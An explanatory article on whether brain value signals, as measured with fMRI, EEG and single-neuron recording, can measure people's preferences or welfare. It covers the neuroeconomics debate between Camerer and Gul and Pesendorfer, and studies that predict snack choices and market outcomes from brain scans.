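# Can Brain Signals of Value Measure What People Want or How Well Off They Are?

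## What is a neural value signal, and what could it be a measure of?

A neural value signal is brain activity that rises and falls with how much a person or animal values an option or outcome. Neuroscientists have found such signals in humans, monkeys and rodents, usually by recording brain activity while the subject chooses between foods, drinks or sums of money. Some economists have hoped to use the signals to measure utility directly, instead of inferring it from choices as earlier economists had to. Some writers on artificial intelligence have hoped that a machine could learn from them what people want. Whether the signals can serve either purpose depends on what the recordings pick up, and on what would make a number read from someone's brain a measure of her preferences or of how well her life is going.

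In a typical experiment, Tang, Fellows and Dagher (2014), in *Behavioral and Neural Valuation of Foods Is Driven by Implicit Knowledge*, gave healthy volunteers a standard meal and scanned their brains three hours later. Each volunteer saw a photograph of a familiar food, such as a chocolate bar or a piece of fruit, for four seconds, then bid between $0 and $5 for it by moving a marker along a scale. Twenty-five people gave usable data. While each volunteer viewed the pictures, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, was higher for foods they later bid more for.

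The bids involved real money and real food. At the end of the session, a computer picked one item and drew a random price. A volunteer who had bid more than that price bought the food at the computer's price and kept the rest of her $5. Otherwise she kept the whole $5 and got no food. Economists call this a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction, and a volunteer's best strategy is to bid exactly what the food is worth to her. Suppose a chocolate bar is worth $2 to her. If she bids $3, she may have to buy it for $2.50, and if she bids $1, she may miss the chance to buy it for $1.50.

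The bid serves as an estimate of the food's subjective value, meaning its worth to this particular chooser. To find activity that follows subjective value, researchers fit a model of roughly this form at each point in the brain:

activity = b₀ + b₁ × bid + noise

They then map where the slope b₁ is reliably above zero across the group. The scale of value in this equation comes entirely from the bids. *Orbitofrontal Cortex Encodes Willingness to Pay in Everyday Economic Transactions* (Plassmann, O'Doherty and Rangel, 2007) had used the same auction with hungry people and found that activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex correlated with their bids.

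### The regions and the instruments

The orbitofrontal cortex lies just above the eye sockets. Its inner part runs into the vmPFC, and laboratories often use the two names for much the same tissue. Tang and colleagues also saw activity follow the bids in many other areas, including the nucleus accumbens (part of the ventral striatum, deep in the brain), the midbrain area that contains most dopamine neurons, the insula and the thalamus. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, narrowed the list by pooling 206 experiments with 3,857 participants. They looked for areas where activity mostly rose with value, both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome, and both for money and for rewards like juice. Only the vmPFC and part of the ventral striatum met all these criteria.

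Unlike the rest, dopamine neurons respond to reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected (Wu and Glimcher, 2018, *The Emerging Standard Neurobiological Model of Decision Making*). A reward that an animal fully expects therefore leaves them firing at their resting rate.

Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. It covers the whole brain and needs no surgery, but it is slow and coarse. The scanner in the snack experiment took an image about every two seconds, made up of cubes 3.5 millimetres on a side. A cube of cortex that size holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. Logothetis (2008), in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, argues that pooling the activity of so many neurons limits the method more than the hardware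 does. This matters for value signals because in monkeys about as many neurons seem to lower their firing as raise it when value goes up, as Bartra and colleagues note. A cube that holds both sorts may show little change. The blood signal also follows the input to a region and the processing inside it more closely than the firing that sends its output to other regions, according to the review *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*.

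More recent work suggests that the link between the fMRI signal and neural activity is even looser. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured oxygen use alongside the ordinary fMRI signal in 40 people who did mental arithmetic and recalled memories. In about 40% of the places where the signal changed significantly, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. On average, oxygen use rose in areas where the signal rose, but changed little in areas where it fell. None of the tasks involved valuing anything, but the mismatches were especially common in the default mode network, which most researchers think includes the vmPFC, so the result is a reason for care with snack experiments too.

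Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp and tracks brain activity with more precise timing than fMRI. In *Dynamic Construction of Stimulus Values in the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, an EEG experiment with appetizing and unpleasant foods, value-related activity occurred in three windows between 150 and 800 milliseconds after each picture appeared. EEG locates activity poorly because the skull blurs the voltages, so researchers can only estimate whether a signal comes from a source as deep as the vmPFC.

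Single-neuron recording is the most direct method, and researchers use it mostly in animals because it requires putting fine electrodes into the brain. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reviews experiments in which monkeys choose between juices. Some orbitofrontal neurons fire according to the value of one of the juices on offer, some according to the value of the juice the monkey chooses, and some according to which juice it chooses. These are the juices' values to the monkey, which experimenters infer from its choices. The firing does not depend on the movement the monkey makes to get the juice, and *Orbitofrontal cortex and the computation of economic value* (2007) treats this as evidence that animals choose between goods rather than between actions.

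In humans, the nearest equivalent comes from patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Shih, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, had 20 people with epilepsy bid on snacks. Only about 30% of the recording sites carried a significant value signal, and those sites were scattered among the others. Each electrode contact still pools the activity of many neurons, and records only from where surgeons needed to place it.

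### Utility, preference and welfare

In the 1930s the economist Paul Samuelson showed that a person whose choices are consistent behaves as if she had a number in her head for each option and always took the option with the highest number. The theorem holds whether or not any such number exists in her brain. Inferring preferences only from choices is called revealed preference. The number inferred for each option, which represents how strongly she prefers it, is called its decision utility.

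Numbers inferred from choices are usually ordinal, meaning they only rank the options. If a function u describes someone's choices, so does any increasing function of u. Assigning 3 to chocolate, 2 to an apple and 1 to crackers therefore describes the same choices as assigning 100, 2 and 1. On a cardinal scale, the relative sizes of the differences are meaningful too. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived such a scale in 1944 from choices between gambles. It fixes utility up to a transformation a·u + b, with a above zero. This means the zero point and the unit can change, as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the ratios between differences stay the same.

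Firing rates are more definite than either, because zero spikes per second means no firing at all, and 40 is twice 20. Wu and Glimcher conclude from this that neural measurements "cannot be measurements of utility itself", but that researchers can look for activity that is linearly related to utility. If a person's neurons fire twice as fast for chocolate as for an apple, we can infer that she values the chocolate twice as much only by assuming that value is proportional to firing, which recordings alone cannot establish.

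Experienced utility is how good or bad an outcome feels while a person is living through it. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues contrasted it with decision utility in 1997. The two can differ. For example, someone may bid high for a bag of crisps and hardly enjoy them. The location of a signal does not show which of the two it reflects. Bartra and colleagues pooled brain imaging studies and found value-related activity in the vmPFC in 22 of 27 studies of the moment of decision and in 72 of 140 studies of the moment of receipt. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex also rises linearly with how pleasant people consciously find smells, flavours and touches, according to the review *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*.

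Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person, and philosophers have three standard theories of it. Hedonists hold that welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of suffering, so measuring it would mean measuring experienced utility. Preference theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants. Many of them count only true preferences, which are those a person would have without error, ignorance or manipulation. Critics doubt that people have such preferences. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, make a person's life better even if the person neither wants nor enjoys them.

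### Correlating, causing, measuring

Writers on value signals often conflate four claims: that the signal correlates with choice, causes choice, measures preference, and measures welfare. The snack experiment supports some of these claims much more strongly than others.

Tang and colleagues tested for correlation. Their result alone would be modest evidence, since their statistical threshold did not correct for the number of places they searched, but the pooled studies support it. It is still unclear exactly what the activity correlates with. The experimenters had picked foods that people in a pilot test all liked, so the most valuable foods were probably also the most exciting ones. Activity in a region that responds to anything exciting, good or bad, would also have correlated with the bids. To tell value from salience (how strongly something grabs attention), an experiment has to include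 punishments. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* did this with 18 participants and found that activity in the vmPFC correlated with value but not salience, while activity in the ventral striatum correlated with both.

A signal can track choices without helping to produce them. The vmPFC might hold a copy of a result that other regions worked out, and we can check this only by interfering with the region. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the medial orbitofrontal cortex in rats, and the rats' choices between goods did not change. The inactivation had worked, because it disrupted their behaviour in a different task known to depend on that region. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*,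 found that rats did need a neighbouring area, the ventrolateral orbitofrontal cortex, and a part of the striatum connected to it, to make economic decisions. In primates the evidence leans towards a causal role. Electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex can bias or disrupt monkeys' choices, and people with disease or dysfunction there make abnormal decisions. These findings are about regions, not the specific activity recorded in the snack experiment. That experiment didn't interfere with the activity, so it cannot show that the activity affected anyone's bid.

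Wu and Glimcher treat the causal link to choice as part of what subjective value is. They argue that because the signals drive action, the signals should agree with choice, allowing for noise, even where the choices break the rules of utility theory. But a signal can cause choices without measuring preference, since a bright wrapper or a habit can push someone towards a snack that she would not, on the whole, rather have. A measure, such as a thermometer, doesn't have to be a cause, but it does have to keep a fixed relation to the quantity of interest. For the snacks, the signal would have to be equal for any two foods between which the volunteer is indifferent, and higher for whichever one she prefers, however else the foods differ.

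Tang and colleagues did not test for this, but one of their findings gives a reason to do so. Activity in the vmPFC correlated with the true caloric density of the foods. So did the average bids, with a correlation of 0.66, although the volunteers' guesses about calories were unrelated to either. The vmPFC activity may have reflected the volunteers' preferences, or only one of the factors that shape them.

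Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026) came closer to the right test in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*. Under the axiom, if someone ranks A above B and B above C, then for some probability p she should be indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. They found this probability from the choices of two macaques. Neurons in the amygdala, another region involved in valuation, responded equally to B and the gamble when the monkeys were indifferent between them. The test was demanding, but it covered two animals and rewards that differed in size and probability. Snacks differ in many more ways, and the neural signal for a given snack may also shift with the other snacks on offer, an effect known as context normalization.

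Even if a scanner could measure a volunteer's preference for crisps over an apple exactly, whether the crisps would be good for her would depend on the theory of welfare. A hedonist will object that the scan was taken before she ate anything. Bids in the experiment were also unrelated to the liking ratings volunteers had given on an earlier day, perhaps because everyone liked all the foods well enough. A preference theorist will ask whether a preference counts if it rests on a sensitivity to calories that she cannot report. An objective-list theorist will point out that 30 of the 50 foods were high-calorie junk food, and that her health matters regardless of what she bids.

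The gap between preference and welfare is especially clear in anorexia nervosa. In *Different brain regions support deliberation during food choice*, patients and healthy people valued foods very differently, yet vmPFC activity weakly tracked each person's own valuations in both groups, with no detectable difference between the groups. The margin of error for this correlation just included zero, so it is only weak evidence. If the result holds, the signal tracks a patient's preference for food that helps keep her ill in the same way that it tracks a healthy person's food preferences.

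### Two uses

Measuring welfare for public policy is the more ambitious use. A government choosing between, say, a park and a bus line could in principle collect readings from the people affected and pick the option with the higher total. The total would be meaningful only if the readings measured welfare, did so on a cardinal scale, and were comparable between people.

The AI proposal has different requirements. Value learning is the task of getting an AI system to infer what people want from evidence about them, and engineers might use neural value signals as the ground truth, or correct answers, for training or checking the system. A program that picks snacks for one person needs only the order of her preferences, so the signal doesn't have to be cardinal or comparable between people. It doesn't have to measure her welfare either, if the aim is just to give her what she wants. But the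 program has to predict her preferences among foods she hasn't looked at in a scanner. And if its training rewards it for raising the signal, the training will favour anything that does so, including wrappers and price labels that don't change the food.

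## Who has proposed measuring utility in the brain, and why?

People hoped to measure utility directly long before brain scanners existed. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", a machine that registers how much pleasure a person feels from moment to moment. Its needle flickers with the passions, steadies during intellectual work, sinks close to zero for hours and occasionally shoots up towards infinity. *The New Science of Pleasure* (McFadden 2013), a history of how economists have studied consumers, opens by quoting this passage. Edgeworth wanted to be free to reason about a perfect instrument, as physicists already were, and did not plan to build one.

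The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had written in 1789 that the utility of an experience depends on its intensity and its duration, among other things. Edgeworth made this exact. If h(t) is the height of the needle at time t, the utility of an episode lasting from time 0 to time T is the area under the curve:

U = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt

Ten minutes at a height of 3 therefore count as much as thirty minutes at a height of 1. Such a sum needs a scale with a true zero, and the scale that von Neumann and Morgenstern later derived from choices between gambles lacks one. Edgeworth also specified that the machine's readings should match "the verdict of consciousness", apart from random error, so it would measure experienced utility, not decision utility.

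### How economists came to do without the meter

Ten years before Edgeworth's book, William Stanley Jevons doubted that anyone would measure feelings directly, and proposed estimating them from their effects. The French engineer Jules Dupuit had already shown one way to make such an estimate in 1844. Suppose someone would pay $5 for her first cup of coffee of the day, $3 for a second and $2 for a third. If coffee costs $2, she buys three cups for $6 that are worth $10 to her, so she gains $4. The calculation requires only knowing what she would buy at each price and assuming that every dollar matters equally to her.

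Later economists dropped feelings from their theories. Irving Fisher argued in 1892 that it was not the business of economics whether a desire came from pleasure, duty or fear. Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) explain in *Neuroeconomics* that this was reasonable at the time, because economists had brought in feelings to predict behaviour. Since behaviour was also their only evidence about feelings, the feelings added nothing to the predictions. Samuelson's theory of revealed preference kept the part that choices could test, which is that someone who takes A when she could have had B should not later take B when she could have A.

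McFadden also describes what economists gave up. Bentham and Edgeworth had attached utility to experiences and treated it as a quantity, almost a physiological one. Their successors attached it to bundles of goods and kept only the ranking of those bundles. They also left out altruism and reciprocity, which earlier economists had discussed at length. In exchange, they got a theory that used the same choices to predict what people would buy and to judge what was good for them. This theory doesn't need a measure of pleasure as long as people choose what is better for them.

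### What the modern proposals claim

Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec reopened the question when brain imaging became common. They wrote that neuroscience had proved Jevons wrong, because it was beginning to allow the direct measurement of thoughts and feelings. They took the theory of the firm as their example. Economists had long treated a firm as a black box that turns labour and capital into output, and then learned a good deal by modelling the contracts and managers inside it. Camerer and colleagues wanted to model what happens inside the individual in the same way.

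Most of their paper is about prediction, and it describes a modest programme and a radical one. The modest programme keeps utility theory and adds variables to it. A model of addiction, for example, can include the sights and places that set off a craving and raise demand for the drug. The radical programme starts from how economics would have looked if its founders had known about the brain, and it casts doubt on some standard concepts. Economists often treat impatience as a single trait, so some studies of schooling use smoking as a rough sign of it. Camerer and colleagues suspect that different choices about the future draw on different mixtures of brain systems, in which case a scanner could not find a single rate of impatience. In unpublished research they cite, people who flossed their teeth also tended to feed parking meters and turn up on time, but dieting and drug use may depend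 on something else.

Camerer and colleagues make only a short, conditional claim about welfare. Some evidence suggests that people can want things they don't enjoy, as many addicts report of their drug. If wanting and liking differ in this way, giving people what they want may not make them better off, and welfare should "presumably" depend on liking. Economists would then need a way to measure liking that doesn't lead to "oppressive paternalism", but Camerer and colleagues do not say that brain scans provide one.

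The neuroscientist Paul Glimcher made a more definite claim in his book *Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis*. Glimcher holds that utility is a physical quantity in the brain, carried by the firing rates of neurons, where Samuelson's theorem had needed no such quantity. Camerer (2013), in *A Review Essay about Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis by Paul Glimcher*, finds the evidence quite strong that the brain learns values through prediction errors, and that it compares them roughly as economists' random utility models describe. In such a model, a person picks A over B when

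v(A) + e(A) > v(B) + e(B)

Here v(A) and v(B) are the steady values of the two options, and the e terms are noise that changes from one occasion to the next. She nearly always takes A when v(A) is far above v(B), but her choice varies when the two are close. In the neural version, the steady values are neurons' average firing rates and the noise is the variability in their firing. Camerer adds that the rates shift with the other options available.

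This is a theory of how choices come about, so it bears on prediction. If firing rates determine what a person picks, they are a physical form of decision utility. Reading Glimcher's claim as a promise to measure welfare requires the further premise that a person's life goes better when those rates are higher. Camerer writes in a review that neuroeconomics may "perhaps" lead to defensible new judgements about welfare, but he is describing the field's aims there. In a later paper, Glimcher and Wu deny that neural measurements are measurements of utility itself, so that paper doesn't support the welfare reading either.

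In 2008, the economist Julian Jamison proposed neural data as one supplement to other evidence of well-being. To serve that purpose, the data only have to carry some information that people's choices and their own reports leave out. This is a much lower standard than Edgeworth's, because the data don't have to agree with the verdict of consciousness or have a true zero.

In a press release from the California Institute of Technology, Antonio Rangel, an economist there, imagined that instead of holding a vote on a new highway, a government might scan the brains of a random sample of the people who would benefit from it. When a government asks people what a public project is worth to them, they have a reason to understate it, because one person's answer hardly affects whether the project goes ahead but can have a large effect on that person's share of the bill. Rangel and his colleagues had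 just used brain scans in a laboratory experiment to make it in people's interest to answer honestly.

Suppose the highway costs $50 million and 200,000 people would use it. It is worth building if they value it at more than $250 each on average. If scans of 500 of them indicate an average of $300, the government builds it. The scans estimate what people would be willing to pay, which is decision utility expressed in dollars. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts a dollar the same whoever would pay it, then determines whether the highway is worth building. Rangel's suggestion therefore keeps economists' usual standard of welfare and offers a way to apply it when people have a reason to lie. The suggestion was a passing remark about a possible future, and was much less developed than the experiment that prompted it.

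### The case for mindless economics

Two economic theorists at Princeton, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, thought most of this was based on a confusion. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), they reject the idea that evidence about the brain can confirm or refute economic models. They also reject the idea that economists should judge welfare by "true utility", meaning what makes people happy, instead of by the utility that governs their choices.

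Brain data cannot refute economic models, they argue, because the models contain no claims about the brain. *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, slides from a talk on their joint work, illustrates this with risk aversion. Camerer and colleagues had traced much risk-averse behaviour to fear, and fear largely to the amygdala. In finance theory, a person is risk averse if each extra dollar adds less to her utility than the one before. She would therefore rather have $50 for certain than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. If she does prefer the $50, no discovery about her amygdala can show that she doesn't. A 2006 Econlib blog post, otherwise critical of the essay, accepts this point and compares the mistake to citing a study of cats against a theorem about prime numbers.

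Gul and Pesendorfer accept psychology as a source of ideas. Their example of how to use it is a 1979 paper by the economist David Kreps, who began from the observation that people like to keep their options open. Suppose a woman has an even chance of winning a lottery and is thinking about buying an expensive car. The car is worth 10 to her if she wins and 0 if she loses, because she couldn't afford to run it. Doing without is worth 4 either way. Committing to the car now is worth 5 on average, but keeping both options open is worth 7, because she can buy the car if she wins and do without if she loses. In the simplest theory of choice, a menu is worth only as much as the best option on it, so keeping both open would be worth 5. Kreps worked out what pattern of choices among menus reveals a taste for flexibility, even if nobody else can tell what the person is uncertain about. An economist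 can therefore test the theory by offering people menus, without needing evidence about how uncertainty feels.

Gul and Pesendorfer think that every theory inspired by the brain or the mind should go through this process. Either it predicts choices that the old theory did not, and observed choices can test it, or it predicts nothing new and is empty. The slides apply this to a theory by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which people compare each option with the one they expect to end up with and find losses painful. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that this theory allows exactly the same choices as an older, plainer one, in which a person compares options two at a time and her rankings need not be transitive. She may prefer A to B and B to C, yet be indifferent between A and C. In their view, the pain of loss therefore adds nothing that an economist could observe.

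The theorem's result depends on letting the theorist choose freely what counts as a gain or a loss. Kőszegi and Rabin wanted psychological evidence to settle that. If it did, their theory would rule out many more choices, which would help make it testable.

Gul and Pesendorfer say that economists define welfare in terms of choice. When an economist says that a change makes someone better off, she means that the person would choose it. Critics can't disprove a definition, only replace it with another, and according to the slides neuroeconomics has none to offer. The definition also suits Gul and Pesendorfer's view of welfare economics, which is that it should take people's preferences as given and ask how well institutions serve them. They call judging people's lives by some other standard "social activism", because it amounts to recommending that people change their preferences or that someone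 in authority overrule them.

Gul and Pesendorfer also have an answer for obvious mistakes. American tourists in London sometimes look left, as they would at home, and step in front of a car coming from the right, even though they don't want to be hit. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest that a limit in the tourists' own minds made the strategy of crossing only when no car is coming unavailable to them. On this view, the accident is evidence of that constraint and not of different preferences.

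### Replies about evidence

In *The case for mindful economics*, Camerer replies that much of the essay he is answering defines economics as the study of choices, and that a definition can't be argued with. He also concedes that the early papers, including the one he wrote with Loewenstein and Prelec, are best read as "speculative grant proposals" about what brain research might find, and that the case for neuroeconomics still rests mostly on promise.

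Camerer says Gul and Pesendorfer were simply wrong to write that nobody could point to a case of observing a choice parameter, such as someone's degree of risk aversion, through brain imaging. By then, Camerer and others had studied ambiguity aversion, the dislike of bets with unknown odds. They estimated each volunteer's aversion from choices for money, and found less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex in people who minded ambiguity less. They then extended this trend down to zero activity to predict how patients with damage to that region would choose. The predicted value of the parameter was 0.85, and the patients' own choices gave 0.82. The match is close, but it is for one number in one group of patients. Gul and Pesendorfer might fairly point out that the researchers also needed the volunteers' choices to calibrate the brain signal before they could use it to predict anything.

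Research on ambiguity also shows why an economist might want brain data even when choices would be enough in principle. According to Camerer, about a dozen theories explain the standard experiments on ambiguity. Economists could distinguish between them by working out and testing what each implies for things like share prices and contracts. Camerer bets that checking which theories fit the brain would narrow them down sooner. Another reason to want brain data is that companies and regulators have to forecast demand for new kinds of product, for which there are no past choices.

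The economist Noah Smith gives a case where one kind of choice data will never be enough, in Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015). Finance theory sets the price of an asset as

p = E[m × x]

where x is what the asset will pay and m is how much investors value a dollar in the circumstances in which it pays. Take a share that pays $100 if a company wins a contract and nothing if it loses. Investors may price it at $40 because they think the chance of winning is 40%. Or they may think the chance is 50% but value a dollar in that event at 80 cents, since they will be well off then anyway. The price is the same in both cases, so prices alone cannot separate beliefs from preferences. A survey of investors' expectations might, and Smith sees no reason in principle why psychological or brain data couldn't help as well.

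Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that prices still test the theory, even if a survey helps to forecast them. That is true, but a survey that helps to forecast prices is hard to call irrelevant. Two further papers object to where Gul and Pesendorfer draw the line between relevant and irrelevant evidence. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because part of its content cannot be captured by any general procedure for observing choices. *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics* calls it arbitrary to count some facts about how people process information as economics and dismiss others.

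They are right that a scan cannot refute the bare claim that people choose as if they maximised utility. But this doesn't make scans useless for predicting what people will choose next, which is mostly what Camerer and colleagues needed scans to do.

### Replies about welfare

Smith's main objection on welfare is that using choice as the standard is a moral decision like any other, so it is activism if using happiness is. Someone has to decide how to combine people's choices into a measure of social welfare. A government could add up everyone's utility or look only at whoever is worst off, and facts about choices don't determine which it should do.

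A reader of the post objected that it confuses two questions: what makes one person better off, which Gul and Pesendorfer were asking, and how to combine the welfare of different people. The reader is right, but the post's objection still applies to a single person. McFadden quotes a 1912 remark by the economist Frank Taussig, who admits that people often buy things that are "in the end harmful" but says that economists must accept the consumer as the final judge. Taussig was deciding whose judgement should count, not reporting a discovery that consumers judge well. There are good reasons for that decision, such as respect for people's freedom, but they are moral reasons. If "better off" merely means "would choose it", a government still needs a reason to care whether people are better off in that sense.

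None of this gives neuroeconomists their own standard of welfare. Camerer compares the revealed-preference approach to an ostrich with its head in the sand, because it assumes that people never make mistaken choices. But he also admits that he has little to say about welfare, and denies that neuroeconomists insist on a new notion of it. He recommends listing the cases in which choices are mistakes and, where possible, using the person's other choices to show that they are mistakes. This position is much closer to Gul and Pesendorfer's than the 2005 suggestion that welfare should rest on liking. The economist Douglas Bernheim and the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli have since raised their own objections to replacing choice with a neural standard.

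Smith thought that Gul and Pesendorfer's position had held up better in practice than in logic. Ten years after their essay, he could not think of a case in which neuroscience had contributed much to economics, and no psychological measure, including happiness, had come close to replacing choice as the usual standard of welfare.

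## How well do brain readings predict what people would choose?

A scan cannot refute an economic theory, but it might still tell an economist what someone would buy. A group that included Camerer, Rangel and Bernheim set out to test this. Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, scanned people while they looked at snacks and used the scans to predict which snacks they would later choose. (This is Alec Smith, not the blogger Noah Smith.)

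Predicting choices from brain responses was meant to help when economists have no past choices to learn from, as with a new product or an unspoilt coastline. In these cases, economists usually ask people what they would pay, but people tend to overstate the amount and favour options that look virtuous. A brain response recorded while someone isn't making a choice might not have the same bias. The method keeps the usual economic standard, because a correct prediction of what someone would choose reveals her preference in the same sense as the choice itself.

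### Predicting snack choices

Thirty-five people came to the laboratory after four hours without food. Eight moved their heads too much in the scanner, which left 27. They looked at pictures of 100 snacks, each three times for 2.75 seconds. They knew they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one of the foods at the end, but they learned only after leaving the scanner that they had to pick one snack from each of a series of pairs and might have to eat one of their picks.

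An earlier study gave some reason to expect a value signal even when people aren't making a decision. Smith and colleagues recount that Lebreton and colleagues asked people in 2009 to judge the age of paintings, faces and houses. Activity in the vmPFC and the ventral striatum still tracked how highly the same people rated those items in a separate task.

For each volunteer, Smith and colleagues took the brain's response to each snack at about 45,000 points. They then fitted a model of this form:

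P(picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g₀ + g·D))

D is the list of differences between the response to A and the response to B, and g is the list of weights, one for each point. With 45,000 weights and only 50 choices, the model can fit those choices perfectly and still fail to predict new ones. The researchers therefore used a method called LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets most weights to zero, leaving about 21 points on average. They fitted the model to 48 of a person's 50 pairs, predicted the choices in the other two, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every pair.

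The researchers had to redesign the test partway through. The first ten volunteers each chose from 200 pairs, so the same snack came up several times, and the model seemed to predict well over 80% of their choices. But with so many points in the brain to search, there is often one that happens to respond only to pretzels, for example, and the model can use it to identify that snack. If someone picked pretzels over crisps and crisps over raisins, the model can then predict that she will pick pretzels over raisins without any information about value. For the remaining 17 volunteers, each snack appeared in only one pair, so every prediction was about two foods that had not been used to fit the model.

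Levy and colleagues had tried something similar in 2011. They located each volunteer's value regions by having her make decisions about lotteries. Then they showed her DVDs, CDs, stationery and more lotteries, and used activity in those regions to predict her later choices between every possible pair. But every few pictures they asked whether she wanted to buy the item, so she may have been considering purchases the whole time. Smith and colleagues make this criticism, and report slightly better accuracy than Levy's team on what was probably a harder task.

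Smith and colleagues' model predicted 61.3% of choices correctly across the 17 volunteers, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 44% to 76%. The model did significantly better than chance for nine people, predicting 68.2% of their choices correctly. For the other eight it was right 53.5% of the time, and Smith and colleagues accept that the method failed for this group.

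This split may exaggerate how much people differ. With 50 choices each, the model has to get about 32 right to do significantly better than chance for one person. If it were 61.3% accurate for everybody, about seven of the 17 would reach that mark by luck, and their average would be well above 61.3%. Smith and colleagues looked for differences between the nine and the eight, but accuracy was unrelated to how quickly people answered occasional questions in the scanner, how much their ratings of the foods varied, or how much they moved. The 61.3% is therefore a safer guide than the 68.2% to how well the method would work on someone new.

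### Calibration

An economist forecasting demand also needs to know how far to trust each prediction. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. But a model that gave every snack a 50% chance of being chosen would be perfectly calibrated and useless. Good predictions also have to be well away from 50%, which statisticians call resolution.

For the nine volunteers with good results, the model gave the snack it predicted an average 72.9% chance of being chosen, and 68.2% of its predictions were right. The predictions with the highest probabilities, averaging 92.7%, were right 84.4% of the time, and those with the lowest, averaging 53.8%, were right 56.7% of the time. In general, when the predicted probability rose by ten percentage points, the success rate rose by about eight.

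For the other eight, the model's average confidence was just as high, at 72.6%, but its high-confidence predictions were no more accurate than its low-confidence ones. So we can't tell from the model's confidence that it is failing for a particular person. Anyone relying on it would first have to check its predictions against some of that person's real choices.

The predictions also drew on activity outside the usual value regions, and accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues used only the vmPFC and the ventral striatum. They point out that the fMRI signal from those two regions is noisy, and that activity elsewhere can help because attention and arousal also tend to rise with value. Combining these signals is fine for predicting choices between ordinary snacks, but anyone measuring value would still have to separate it from attention and arousal.

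The method worked better for group averages, since averaging cancels out much of the noise in individual scans. Each volunteer had seen different pairs of snacks, so the researchers could not predict what share of the group would pick a given snack. Instead, they used data from all 27 people to predict the group's average liking rating for each snack. The model correctly placed 73% of the snacks above or below the median, and its predicted ratings accounted for 20% of the variation in the real ones.

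A model that worked for new people as well as new foods would not need recalibrating for each person. Smith and colleagues tested this by fitting the model to 14 volunteers and predicting the ratings of the other 13, using 200 random splits. Accuracy fell to 60.3%, although the model's average confidence was 79.7%. The predicted ratings now accounted for only 9% of the variation.

### Do scans add anything to asking?

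The simplest alternative to scanning people is to ask them what they like. After making their choices, the volunteers rated every snack from −3 to 3, and they had picked the higher-rated snack in 85% to 90% of cases. The scans were right 61% of the time. This comparison is unfair to the scans, because people may adjust their ratings to match what they have just chosen. Ratings collected beforehand would probably have predicted choices less well, but the gap is large.

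Scans could still be useful if they picked up something that the ratings missed. To find out, researchers would have to test whether ratings and scans together predict choices about new items better than ratings alone. Smith and colleagues leave this test to later work, along with the question of whether cheaper measurements such as pupil size would do as well. They are optimistic that scans could add something because people may not be conscious of everything that influences their choices.

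Brain scans could help most where people's answers are least reliable, but their predictions are also hardest to check in those cases. For example, nobody can observe what people would pay to protect a coastline if they never face that choice. Smith and colleagues reply that economists often make predictions that nobody can verify, and that it is reasonable to trust a relationship that has held up across many similar cases. They admit that this assumes the relationship is stable, which they can argue for but not test. Their own evidence covers only snacks, so for now it gives little support to predictions about coastlines.

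### Forecasting other people's choices

Brain data have compared better with behavioural data when used to forecast a market. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, used scans from two earlier experiments, one in which 37 people decided whether to fund crowdfunding projects and another in which 40 people decided whether to watch videos. The researchers then collected online choices from 2,956 people about the projects and 992 about the videos.

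Activity in the scanned people's nucleus accumbens reliably forecast what the online groups chose, but the scanned people's own choices did not. For the crowdfunding projects, the scanned group's choices alone accounted for 10% of the variation in the projects' online popularity. Adding activity from the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex raised this to 31%. For the videos, the same addition raised the figure from less than 1% to 23%. Nearly all the improvement seems to come from the nucleus accumbens. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted the scanned people's own choices but did not significantly improve forecasts of the online groups' choices.

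To explain how a group's brain activity could forecast a market better than its choices, Genevsky and colleagues divide the value of an option into two parts:

value to a person = part shared with others + part specific to that person

Suppose a video has a shared appeal of 2, and the personal tastes of the people in the scanner happen to add another 3. Across the public, personal tastes average out to zero, so the scanned group's choices will make the video look far more popular than it is. A brain signal that reflects only the shared appeal will avoid this error. On this account, the nucleus accumbens registers an early emotional response that people largely share, and the medial prefrontal cortex combines it with more personal considerations.

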